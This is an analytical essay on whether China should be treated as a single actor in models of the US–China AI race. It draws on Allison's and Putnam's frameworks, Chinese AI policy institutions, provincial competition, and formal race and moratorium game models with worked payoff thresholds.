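# Treating China as a Single Actor in Analysis of the US–China AI Race

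## What it means to treat a state as a single actor

In the study of international relations, a unitary actor is a state that an analyst models as one decision-maker with consistent goals. Newspapers do this informally when they write that Beijing wants this or Washington fears that. The habit matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because so much writing on AI strategy concerns a race between the United States and China, in which each side speeds up AI development for fear that the other will get ahead. Most accounts of the race describe two competitors. A 2019 report for the US Congress, which Zeng (2020) quotes in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, said that most analysts saw China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" as an advantage over the American one.

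Treating China as a single actor involves at least three assumptions: that it ranks possible outcomes in one consistent order, that it has one level of tolerance for risk, and that the rest of the state carries out whatever the leaders choose. Consistency is harder for a group than for a person. Suppose three agencies must choose between racing ahead with a technology, developing it slowly and halting it. Agency A prefers them in that order. Agency B prefers slow development, then a halt, then racing. Agency C prefers a halt, then racing, then slow development. In majority votes, racing beats slow development, slow development beats a halt, and a halt beats racing. The group has no consistent ranking even though each agency does, a problem the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Chinese ministries do not settle policy by majority vote, and a leader who can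 overrule them all can end the cycle by imposing one ranking. Whether China's choices are consistent therefore depends a good deal on how often such a leader steps in.

### Allison's three models

The classic treatment of the problem is Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), about the thirteen days in October 1962 when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that most analysts of foreign policy rely on a model they have not consciously chosen. In this "rational policy" model (Model I), a government acts for reasons, and analysts explain an action by showing why it was a sensible choice given the government's aims. Allison proposed two alternatives. In the organisational process model (Model II), government action is the output of large organisations following their routines. In the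 bureaucratic politics model (Model III), it is the result of bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power.

Allison illustrates the difference with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which was spending heavily on a system to shoot down ballistic missiles while it also seemed to be seeking better relations with Washington. President Lyndon Johnson called this a paradox. Allison replied that it is a paradox only if one assumes that a single, consistent mind chose both policies. A Model II analyst would ask which organisation was building the system, and whether it was simply continuing an established programme. A Model III analyst would ask who in Moscow favoured the system, who favoured détente, and what bargain they had struck. On either account, the Soviet Union could pursue both policies without anyone having chosen the combination.

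Allison also compared foreign policy to a chess game watched on a screen that shows the moves but not the players. An observer would naturally assume that one person is moving the pieces to win. After several games, the observer might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players with different objectives who bargain over every move.

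Allison granted that Model I had served well for many purposes, and he did not want to discard it. He deliberately chose the missile crisis as a hard test for the alternatives, because one would expect Model I to do best when a small group is deciding under threat of annihilation. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". The models are probably safer as a list of questions to ask about a government than as theories that predict what it will do.

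### Putnam's two-level game

Allison's models concern how one government comes to act. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described negotiation between two such governments as a two-level game. Each leader negotiates with the foreign counterpart and also with agencies, parties and interest groups at home. A move that makes sense in one negotiation can be ruinous in the other.

Robert Putnam's leading case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam's research suggested that the main governments would not have adopted these policies without the negotiation, and that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other countries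 were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but posed as reluctant. Because his government was divided, an analyst could not have given a good account of what "Germany" wanted in 1978.

The central concept is the win-set, which is the set of all possible international deals that the necessary domestic groups would accept if they could only say yes or no. Two governments can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap. Suppose they are negotiating over how many inspections a year each will allow. Country A wants many, and its domestic groups will reject any deal with fewer than three. Country B wants few, and its groups will reject any deal with more than seven. Any number from three to seven can pass. If opinion in B hardens and its limit falls to four, only three or four inspections remain possible, so B's tighter constraints at home get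 it a deal closer to what it wants. If the limit falls to two, no deal is possible. A smaller win-set thus helps a negotiator get better terms but raises the risk of getting no deal.

They also raise the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it could keep its promise but chooses to cheat, which is the usual worry in writing about arms races. It defects involuntarily when the leader meant the promise but cannot get others at home to carry it out. The two can look alike from outside, and a leader who has cheated has reason to blame obstruction at home.

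Domestic constraints on a government do not require elections. Putnam used "ratification" for any process, formal or informal, that a deal must survive at home, and pointed to the Japanese military's special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A ministry can block a deal by stalling, much as a hostile parliament can by voting against it. Putnam also criticised an earlier model of the Cold War in which the American president played to a domestic audience while the Soviet leadership faced no domestic constraints. The same asymmetry appears in writing on AI. Zeng quotes the futurist Amy Webb, who in 2019 described China's AI push as part of a coordinated effort under President Xi Jinping and America's as driven mainly by market forces and consumerism.

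Putnam's scheme still simplifies by giving each side a single chief negotiator, so it works best where someone does speak for the state. Putnam doubted that this was always the case. He suggested treating "the state" as a plural noun because the people at the top so often disagree.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

China specialists had been working on a similar problem. Fragmented authoritarianism is the view that Chinese policy comes from bargaining among agencies and levels of government under one ruling party. Brødsgaard, a scholar of Chinese politics, traces the term to Lieberthal and Oksenberg's *Policy making in China* (1988). In the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992), Kenneth Lieberthal stated the core claim that authority below the very peak of the system is fragmented and disjointed.

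Much of this comes from bureaucratic rank. Every Chinese public body has one, and cannot give orders to another body of equal rank. A project that involves several ministries and a province may need the consent of all of them, which gives each something close to a veto. The market reforms that began in the late 1970s strengthened this effect. Local governments and agencies gained money from outside the central budget that they could spend on their own priorities. Leaders also became less inclined to purge officials who had backed a losing proposal, so officials argued harder for what they wanted.

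Lieberthal acknowledged that the evidence came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, because those were the ones that let foreign scholars in, and that hardly anyone had systematically interviewed officials above the level of vice-minister. The 1992 volume found much less bargaining in education, personnel policy and the armed forces. At the top, personal relationships counted for more than institutions, and no rule stopped the leaders from overriding everyone below them. The theory therefore applies best to subsidies for data centres and factories, and least well to military AI or a decision to halt the development of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all fields). It also predates Xi, who has spent more than a decade concentrating power in the top Party and government leadership in Beijing.

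### Who is who in Chinese AI policy

The Chinese Communist Party has its own hierarchy alongside the government's, and committees inside government offices. Writers call the Party and the government together the party-state. The Party holds the real power, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace stresses in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI.

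The Politburo, about two dozen senior Party leaders under Xi, is at the top. Its members want above all to keep the Party in control, and then to make China richer and stronger. They set the general direction of policy and can stop anything they dislike. Zhang (2026), in *Politburo Meeting Sets Tone for "15th Five-Year Plan" Start*, reported that they took up the "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through industry at a meeting on the economy in April 2026. They seldom write the rules themselves. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found no sign that Xi had micromanaged AI regulation, though Xi had micromanaged regulation in other fields, such as private tutoring.

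The State Council, China's cabinet, has to deliver growth and jobs. It controls the large national plans, including the 2017 AI development plan and the 2025 AI Plus plan, and decides which laws the government will prepare. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* reports that these include comprehensive AI legislation. In October 2026, the council's General Office issued opinions on protecting employment as AI develops, according to the index of official documents in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*.

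Below the State Council, three agencies matter most for what follows. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is mainly concerned with political control of online content. It is also in charge of drafting binding AI rules and of the system under which companies register and test their models. The CAC doubles as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which puts it close to the top leadership. In the past two years or so, its staff have also taken up other dangers, such as psychological harm and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

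The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants Chinese industry to grow and to use AI, and it controls many of the technical standards and much of the testing that companies rely on. One of its officials said China had set nearly 200 key AI standards so far, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) wants fair competition and consumer protection, and it enforces rules against monopolies and unfair pricing. A fourth body, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), is the economic planning agency. According to Sheehan's guide, the leadership assigned it to coordinate AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared, without announcing it, and nobody outside can tell how well the coordination works.

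Provincial and city governments want local growth and money from Beijing, and they control local budgets and industrial policy. Large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance want profits and freedom to launch new products. They control the engineers, the data and many of the systems that the rules cover.

These bodies often act jointly. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) bears the names of eight of them, including the CAC, the NDRC and SAMR. In November 2026 MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC jointly issued a plan for communication networks suited to AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026). Allison's observer at the screen would see each as a single move. Eight names on a document may mean that the agencies are all serving a single plan, or that all eight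 had to agree before it could be issued. Sheehan's account of the CAC gives some support to the second reading. In his account, CAC officials write the draft, often with help from experts attached to other ministries, and bring in other agencies as co-signatories when the text becomes final, which wins those agencies' support and helps with enforcement.

### Three questions that run together

Arguments about China as a single actor tend to mix up three questions: whether China is internally divided, whether its leaders respond to the public, and whether either fact changes its conduct abroad. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. Ministries can fight over budgets for years without caring what the public thinks. A united leadership may still give way to public anger because it fears unrest. And a government may be both divided and responsive when it regulates food delivery apps,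 for example, yet still behave towards the United States exactly as a single actor would.

The evidence needed also differs. Leaked quarrels and contradictory policies can show division. Responsiveness is harder to show, because it requires a policy that the leaders would not have adopted without public pressure, and officials may use an outcry to justify what they already meant to do. For conduct abroad, the test is whether China acted, or refused to act, differently than a single leader with the same goals would have.

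Some evidence of this kind comes from the provinces. They sign their own trade and investment agreements with governments as far away as Africa, and Yunnan and Guangxi lead China's relations with the countries of the Mekong region, according to CKGSB's *A political give and take*. But this evidence doesn't concern advanced AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more relevant. It argues that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced models, so even a deal both presidents wanted might achieve little. It finds much the same gap in Washington, and it still counts mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental. If this is right, division within the Chinese state limits what its leaders can deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection, but doesn't necessarily change what they want.

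### Three positions

Some writers hold that China can be modelled as one player in strategic analysis, and formal models of AI races make this assumption. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, offers empirical grounds for it. Johnson describes a directed party-state effort to achieve breakthroughs at the frontier and to spread AI through the economy, and says Chinese planners treat these aims as supporting each other.

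Zeng holds nearly the opposite view, that China's AI effort is the sum of competing domestic interests and that analysts have mistaken a loose slogan for a master plan.

The remaining view is that the Party decides, but under pressure from below. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view. In Sheehan's account, the first push for regulation comes from the Party's own worries about online content. Mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and companies then reshape the rules before they become final.

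## The case for modelling China as one player

Writers who treat China as one player in the AI race seldom defend the choice. Katzke and Futerman (2024) are unusually open about this in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they say that they assume, without arguing for it, that states are rational and well informed. Other writers could offer arguments for the choice, some of them good. These arguments are easier to judge when applied to a specific model.

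### From development teams to states

The early formal work on AI races modelled teams of developers rather than countries. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Taking care slows a team down, but the less care the winner takes, the greater the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Teams cut more corners when they have more to lose from a rival's victory and when they know more about one another's progress. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls the second effect an information hazard. A development team usually has someone in charge, so treating it as one decision-maker loses little realism.

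Policy writers, meanwhile, were describing a China that could be modelled as one team. The 2019 remark about a "unified, whole-of-government effort" came from the US Congressional Research Service. Zeng collects others like it, including Ives and Holzmann's 2018 claim that China's top-down approach mobilised huge amounts of capital and labour towards a specific target, even at the risk of waste. Some analysts urged Washington to copy the approach. Zeng rejects this picture but accepts that Xi's description of AI as a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition shows a leader thinking in terms of rivalry between great powers.

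By 2024 the argument was about states competing to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reconstruct it from writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps including the ability to disable a rival's nuclear forces. The United States could not tolerate a rival gaining that advantage, so it has to build superintelligence first. In November 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks. The case for racing holds only if the rival state understands the advantage, wants it and can organise itself to gain it.

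*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also relies on treating each country as one player. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), it outlines how the United States and China might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Such a threat works only if someone in the threatened country weighs it and can stop the project. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2026 RAND Corporation report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, also compares the strategies of whole states. According to Roussel and colleagues, it adds the returns that states earn on the way to AGI and their beliefs about AGI's costs and arrival date.

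In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, the players are two firms. Each chooses how fast to develop its technology, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would want to change alone) is a race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold back without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build up a lead before its rival responds.

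In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Formally, the model stays the same when countries replace firms, but a chief executive can order a slowdown on a given day, whereas China's president would have to get Alibaba, ByteDance and every other serious developer to slow down together.

### A model of a moratorium

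Roussel and colleagues built their model to answer the objection that a state which stopped developing superintelligence alone would hand the lead to its rival. Critics raised this objection after the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation with which two of the seven authors are affiliated, called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. The commentator treated one company's plans as a decision by China. Roussel and colleagues do not challenge that inference, but ask whether two self-interested states might each prefer to stop.

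In the model, each state chooses once whether to race, which means continuing development with standard precautions, or to pause, which means halting for a time to make development as safe as possible. For each state, the contest can end in a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both sides. Five quantities determine which choice is better for a state.

| Quantity | Meaning | Values |
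|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | The leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and national wealth, rolled into one number | 0 (parity) upwards |
| Winner's advantage, W | How much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely | 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| Cost of lost control, C | The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1 | Can exceed 1 |
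| Uncertainty, σ | How unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence | Above 0 |
| Safety level, s | The chance that the winner keeps control of what it builds | 1 for a pause, 0.85 for racing |

A state's expected payoff is then

Payoff = P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

where s₁ is its own safety level and s₂ is its rival's. The first bracket covers the case in which the state wins. With probability s₁ it keeps control and receives 1, and otherwise it suffers C. The second bracket covers a win by the rival, after which the state receives 1 − W if the rival keeps control and suffers C if the rival does not. The loser suffers as much from lost control as the winner.

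The figure of 0.85 implies a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. Roussel and colleagues base this risk on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The 15 percent is a judgement, since no survey produced it directly.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them and σ is the uncertainty. At parity, this probability is one half. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, so racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the two states are level, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

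Comparing the payoffs from pausing and racing gives two thresholds. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause as well once

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

If its rival races, the state does best to pause anyway once

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

For two equally capable states with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.59 and the second about 8.86. A state will join its rival in a pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. To pause while its rival races on, it has to think losing control would be almost nine times as bad.

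Putting three values of C into the payoff function shows how the game changes:

| C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues call this region Preemption. When C is 5, in the region labelled Trust, each state's best reply is to copy its rival, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, a result labelled Safe Harmony.

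A fourth region, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. If the gap is 0.2 and nothing else changes, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. The leader will pause whatever its rival does once C reaches 1.35. The laggard will not pause until C reaches 3.56, even if the leader does. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. So if the United States led and both countries feared losing control equally, the United States would pause and China would race purely because it was behind.

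The thresholds are sensitive to the other inputs too. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them at parity from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing helps less when nobody knows what it takes to win. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91. They also depend on how a pause is defined. When both states pause, the formula still produces a winner, who builds superintelligence without risk. A government that expected a moratorium to be permanent, or to leave some danger, would value it differently.

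### Where China becomes a number

Nothing in these equations is specific to China. They treat it as either the leader or the laggard in capability, with one chance of winning and one choice to make. C represents how bad a country thinks a loss of control would be, and the model uses the same C for both countries. Setting C at 5 therefore assumes that China as a whole has one estimate of this harm, that the United States shares it, and that everybody in China who could build superintelligence will act on it.

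Roussel and colleagues recognise that governments act on what they perceive, and they argue that the perceived cost is rising. Most of their evidence comes from the West: a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and an executive order by President Biden. American polls are no evidence of what the Politburo would give up to avoid losing control of AI. China was one of 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, but its signature is only weak evidence of that.

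Roussel and colleagues address some of this in their list of limitations. They suggest that later models should let the players hold different beliefs about C. Under the heading "nested games", they also acknowledge that they treat nations as rational actors, although policy really comes from many people inside each nation who are playing games of their own. They don't describe a Chinese case, but they give the example of a US president who faces an election every four years and may favour short-term moves that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

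### Every model leaves something out

The simplest defence of modelling China as one player is that a model has to leave out most of what its author knows. In a footnote, Bendor and Hammond retell Lewis Carroll's story of a nation that made a map on the scale of a mile to the mile. The farmers objected that it would shut out the sunlight, so people used the country itself as the map. Race models also become harder to use as they gain detail. A model with one player per country and two options per player has four possible outcomes, while a model with four domestic players per country has 256. The analyst would then still have to work out how those domestic players bargain.

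Bendor and Hammond explain that scholars of international relations treat states as single actors mainly so they can concentrate on how states react to one another. The payoff table above illustrates the benefit by showing how two sensible governments could end up in a race that both would prefer to avoid. No account of Chinese ministries alone could explain that.

They also argue that Allison's version of the single actor was so crude that it was bound to perform badly. Allison mostly considered one goal at a time, although rational choice theory allows an actor to have several. His unitary actor also faced no uncertainty about its rival. A better version could explain much apparently inconsistent behaviour. A single leader who wants both rapid growth and tight political control might subsidise AI companies while restricting their products. Unpredictable behaviour can also be deliberate,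 as when an inspector varies the timing of visits so that the other side can't predict them. Mixed signals from Beijing are therefore poor evidence on their own that nobody is in charge.

The study of nuclear deterrence offers a related defence. In the 1980s several scholars argued that case studies of real crises had shown the rational theory of deterrence to be wrong. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, replied that these studies offered impressive historical insight but did not meet the standard for a replacement theory. Critics of race models likewise need to show that quarrels among Chinese agencies lead to a different choice from the one a single player would make.

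This defence is weaker for AI than for deterrence. Researchers could compare deterrence theory with a long record of crises, but nobody has yet seen a state decide whether to halt the development of superintelligence, and nobody can measure C. There is less reason to trust a race model, so its assumptions need more support from other sources.

Defenders can fairly add that the models simplify the United States just as much, reducing it to one number on one side of a gap, with no Congress, courts or competing laboratories. That rebuts the charge that the mathematics is biased, but American readers may still get a more distorted picture of China than of the United States. They know how their own government works and will mentally correct for what the models leave out. Few of them can do the same for China.

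### When a divided state behaves like one player

A second defence is that only China's final national decision matters to a rival. If a cluster of Chinese data centres trains a dangerous system, Americans face the same danger whether the Politburo ordered the project or a provincial governor wanted the investment. The payoff function therefore omits motive, and the model only requires China to behave as if it were a single mind.

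Economists call this the "as if" argument. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman observed that an expert billiards player makes shots as if by solving equations of motion. The player doesn't actually solve them, but a theory built on the equations can still predict the shots. The comparison may not hold for a government, which, unlike a billiards player, is made up of many people.

The political scientist Christopher Achen titled a 1989 conference paper *When Is a State with Bureaucratic Politics Representable as a Unitary Rational Actor?* A state whose officials disagree and bargain can still act as one rational actor would, but only if the bargaining meets certain conditions. A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi helps show what these conditions involve. Suppose every agency has consistent preferences over risky options, the state does too, and the state is indifferent between two options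 whenever all its agencies are. Then the state's preferences must be a weighted sum of the agencies' preferences, with weights that can represent power.

In the earlier example of three agencies whose majority votes formed a cycle, A's order was race, slow, halt; B's was slow, halt, race; and C's was halt, race, slow. Suppose each agency gives its first choice 10 points, its second 5 and its last 0, and these points are weighted by the agencies' shares of power, which are 50 percent for A, 30 percent for B and 20 percent for C. Racing then scores 6, slow development 5.5 and a halt 3.5, so the government has a consistent ranking even though its members still disagree.

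But the ranking holds only while the weights stay the same. If A and B swap shares, slow development scores 6.5, a halt 4.5 and racing 4. A foreign observer would think China had changed its mind, when only the balance of influence had changed. An analyst can handle one such shift by updating the payoffs. Weights that differ from issue to issue, so that one coalition decides on data centres and another on safety tests, are much harder to handle. An even bigger problem for the model is that the rival's own moves might shift the weights. If American export controls strengthened the officials in Beijing who favoured racing, China's payoffs would depend on American strategy, whereas race models fix the payoffs before play begins.

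The agencies must also broadly agree on the facts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, and the result generally fails when people differ both in what they want and in what they expect. This is a serious restriction for superintelligence, because the probability of losing control is one of the main things experts dispute. Someone also has to compare all the options together. If ministries decide in sequence, the result may depend on which ministry drafts the first proposal. Finally, companies and local governments have to carry out the state's choice. Bendor and Hammond point out that coordinating many officials is difficult even when they share the same goals, so shared goals within the Party would not guarantee that the choice is carried out.

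Where the conditions do hold, a single player can represent internal disagreement in the moratorium model. Payoffs change in direct proportion to C, so a weighted average of several agencies' payoffs is the same as the payoff of one player with the average C. Suppose officials with 60 percent of the influence put C at 1, the rest put it at 12, and they agree about everything else. At parity, the first group would always race and the second would always pause. The government as a whole would act as if C were 5.4 and copy its rival, a policy neither group would have chosen alone.

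### Why one-party rule might help

Defenders can argue that China comes closer to meeting these conditions than a democracy does. It has no opposition party waiting to reverse its policies and no national election that redistributes power on a fixed date. The American record shows how much elections can matter. Roussel and colleagues count Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, among the signs that states were taking the danger more seriously. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term in January 2025. An analyst who had used the order to estimate C for the United States would have had to revise the estimate immediately.

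China has had the same top leader since 2012, and even the scholars who described Chinese authority as fragmented made an exception for the top. A leader who can overrule everyone has a weight close to 1 in Harsanyi's weighted sum. Disagreement lower down then has little effect on the final choice, and most of the conditions on bargaining become easy to satisfy. The argument is strongest for decisions that would certainly reach Xi personally, such as signing a treaty to halt superintelligence.

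The case for modelling China as one player is weaker for decisions that do not reach the top leadership. The leadership can overrule a ministry, but Sheehan's finding that Xi had not micromanaged AI regulation suggests that it used this power only to a limited extent, at least in that area. One-party rule is also not enough to establish whether the leadership is steering a national drive towards AGI, which requires separate evidence.

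Concentrated power does not guarantee steady preferences. Beijing defended its strict Covid controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022. A single player can change course abruptly, and a country where one person's view outweighs all others has fewer institutions to slow the change. One-party rule is therefore better evidence that China has one decision-maker than that its C will stay where an analyst has put it.

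Even in a one-party state, the single-actor assumption also requires much more of the government when the choice is to pause than when it is to race. A country can race without anyone deciding that it should, if enough companies and local governments are pursuing AI for their own reasons, but it can pause only if all of them stop.

### Planning for a coordinated opponent

The last defence does not require the assumption to be true. A planner in Washington may suspect that China's AI effort is poorly coordinated and still think it wise to prepare for a disciplined rival. Overrating China's unity would waste money and effort, but underrating it could lose the United States a contest that nobody gets to repeat. The greater the military advantage from superintelligence, the worse the second error is compared with the first. Katzke and Futerman do not make this argument, but it follows from premises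 they attribute to supporters of a race.

This is a reasonable rule for some purposes, such as protecting laboratories from espionage, where preparing for a capable opponent has few side effects. It works less well as a reason to race, because a planner who assumes China is unified enough to race must also assume it is unified enough to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that the same premises make a race extremely dangerous. A rational China that believed an American superintelligence could disable its nuclear forces would have grounds to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps through cyber operations or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. They see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely.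 Or China might expect to win, in which case the race is close and the United States might lose it.

A China that acts as a single planner would also be a good negotiating partner. A government that can direct all its companies towards superintelligence can presumably direct them away from it, and it is less likely to break a promise because others at home refuse to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and conclude that both sides should prefer verified restraint. Roussel and colleagues assume two unitary states and argue that a moratorium can serve each one's interest. Treating China as one player is therefore compatible with both hawkish advice and advice to seek mutual restraint.

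The prudence argument usually favours racing because it also assumes that a coordinated China would choose to race, which does not follow from unity. In the moratorium model, with the same two evenly matched states as before, how confident a planner must be that the rival will pause depends on C. If C is 2, pausing is the better choice only when the planner thinks there is at least a 79 percent chance that the rival will pause too, so suspicion is a sensible default. If C is 5, a 20 percent chance is enough. If planners on both sides nonetheless assumed that the other would race, both states would race and each would end up with −0.33, when each could have had 0.50.

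## The case that China is many actors under one party

There are two objections to treating China as a single actor. One is that the Chinese state is too divided to pursue a single AI policy. The other is that China's leaders do make the decisions, but under pressure from the people they govern.

### Slogans, subsidies and provincial plans

Zeng makes the fullest case that the state is divided. Zeng starts with the market reforms, which made provincial and city governments responsible for growth in their areas and gave them more money of their own. Some economists call the result "federalism, Chinese style", because local governments have wide economic powers but no separation of powers or popular elections. Provinces compete for investment, workers and companies.

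The top leadership in Beijing cannot run China's economy by detailed command. According to Zeng, it relies instead on slogans loose enough for each province to adapt, such as "develop AI". Local officials adopt the slogan because it brings money and approval, then use it to justify projects that suit their own area. Foreigners who see dozens of governments repeating the same phrase conclude that China is making a coordinated national effort.

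Local policies also become national ones. Cities such as Wuxi offered incentives to attract entrepreneurs back from overseas, other cities copied them, and the central government eventually made the idea national talent policy. Zeng argues that AI policy followed the same route. The State Council published its national AI plan in July 2017, but 14 provincial-level governments had already issued 20 AI plans between them in 2015 and 2016. All 14 issued further plans after the national one, many of which continued or modified their old ones. Zeng calls this "old wine in a new bottle". A province could get central support for an existing programme by relabelling it as a response to Beijing.

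Zeng also adds up the provinces' growth targets. The national plan aimed for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. Eleven provinces published targets for that year that totaled 344 billion yuan. Shanghai (100 billion) and Sichuan (50 billion) alone would have met the national target. One widely cited estimate put the whole industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019. If Beijing had divided a national goal among the provinces, their targets should have added up to roughly that goal. They look more like bids for attention. But officials who want to please a powerful superior also make inflated bids, so the targets are poor evidence that local governments ignored Beijing.

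The competition was wasteful because provinces offered similar tax breaks, cheap rents and subsidies to the same small pool of engineers and companies. Zeng cites a 2018 report in which the consultancy Deloitte said that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to obtain state money. That figure is hard to take literally, since nobody agreed on what counted as AI, but even a much lower one would mean that public money meant for AI was going to companies that didn't work on it.

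### Rival ministries and conduct abroad

Central agencies compete too. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, traced an apparent struggle over who would run AI policy. A three-year plan issued in 2016 made four agencies responsible for promoting the AI industry: the NDRC, MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The 2017 national plan then called for an office inside the science ministry to implement it, and did not mention the other three agencies. In December 2017, MIIT issued its own three-year AI plan. By the time the new office opened, 15 bodies shared the work.

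Ding's evidence is mostly indirect, since it depends on which agencies each plan named. But there was a precedent in 2004, when scientists and officials quarrelled so seriously over an earlier national science plan that prominent Chinese scientists criticised the draft in *Nature*.

Ding rejected the idea that China's approach was "top-down and monolithic", but accepted that the central government played an important guiding role. Ding's report also counts against Zeng's claim that global geopolitical factors are "largely irrelevant" to China's AI plans. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Two professors who advised on the national plan called this a "Sputnik moment" for China. Some analysts also noticed similarities between the plan and AI reports from the Obama administration. Although provincial governments may have been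 thinking mainly about money, the people drafting the national plan were paying attention to the United States.

The most important question for race models is whether these rivalries affect China's conduct abroad. Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri's *Fractured China* (2021) argues that they do. Its opening chapter, *State Transformation and Chinese Foreign Policy*, describes three changes in the Chinese state since 1978. Authority has split among more agencies (fragmentation) and moved down to provinces and cities (decentralisation), and bodies that once dealt only with domestic matters now operate overseas (internationalisation). Top leaders mostly steer these bodies with broad guidelines, which a lower-level body can lobby to change, interpret to suit itself, or sometimes ignore.

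The best-known case is the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure in other countries. In a 2019 article, Jones and Zeng argued that subnational bodies competing for resources did much to shape it, and that the results sometimes undermined Beijing's foreign policy aims. Many foreign analysts instead treat the initiative as a grand strategy for reshaping the world order. Zeng also points to contradictory Chinese behaviour in the South China Sea and even in nuclear governance.

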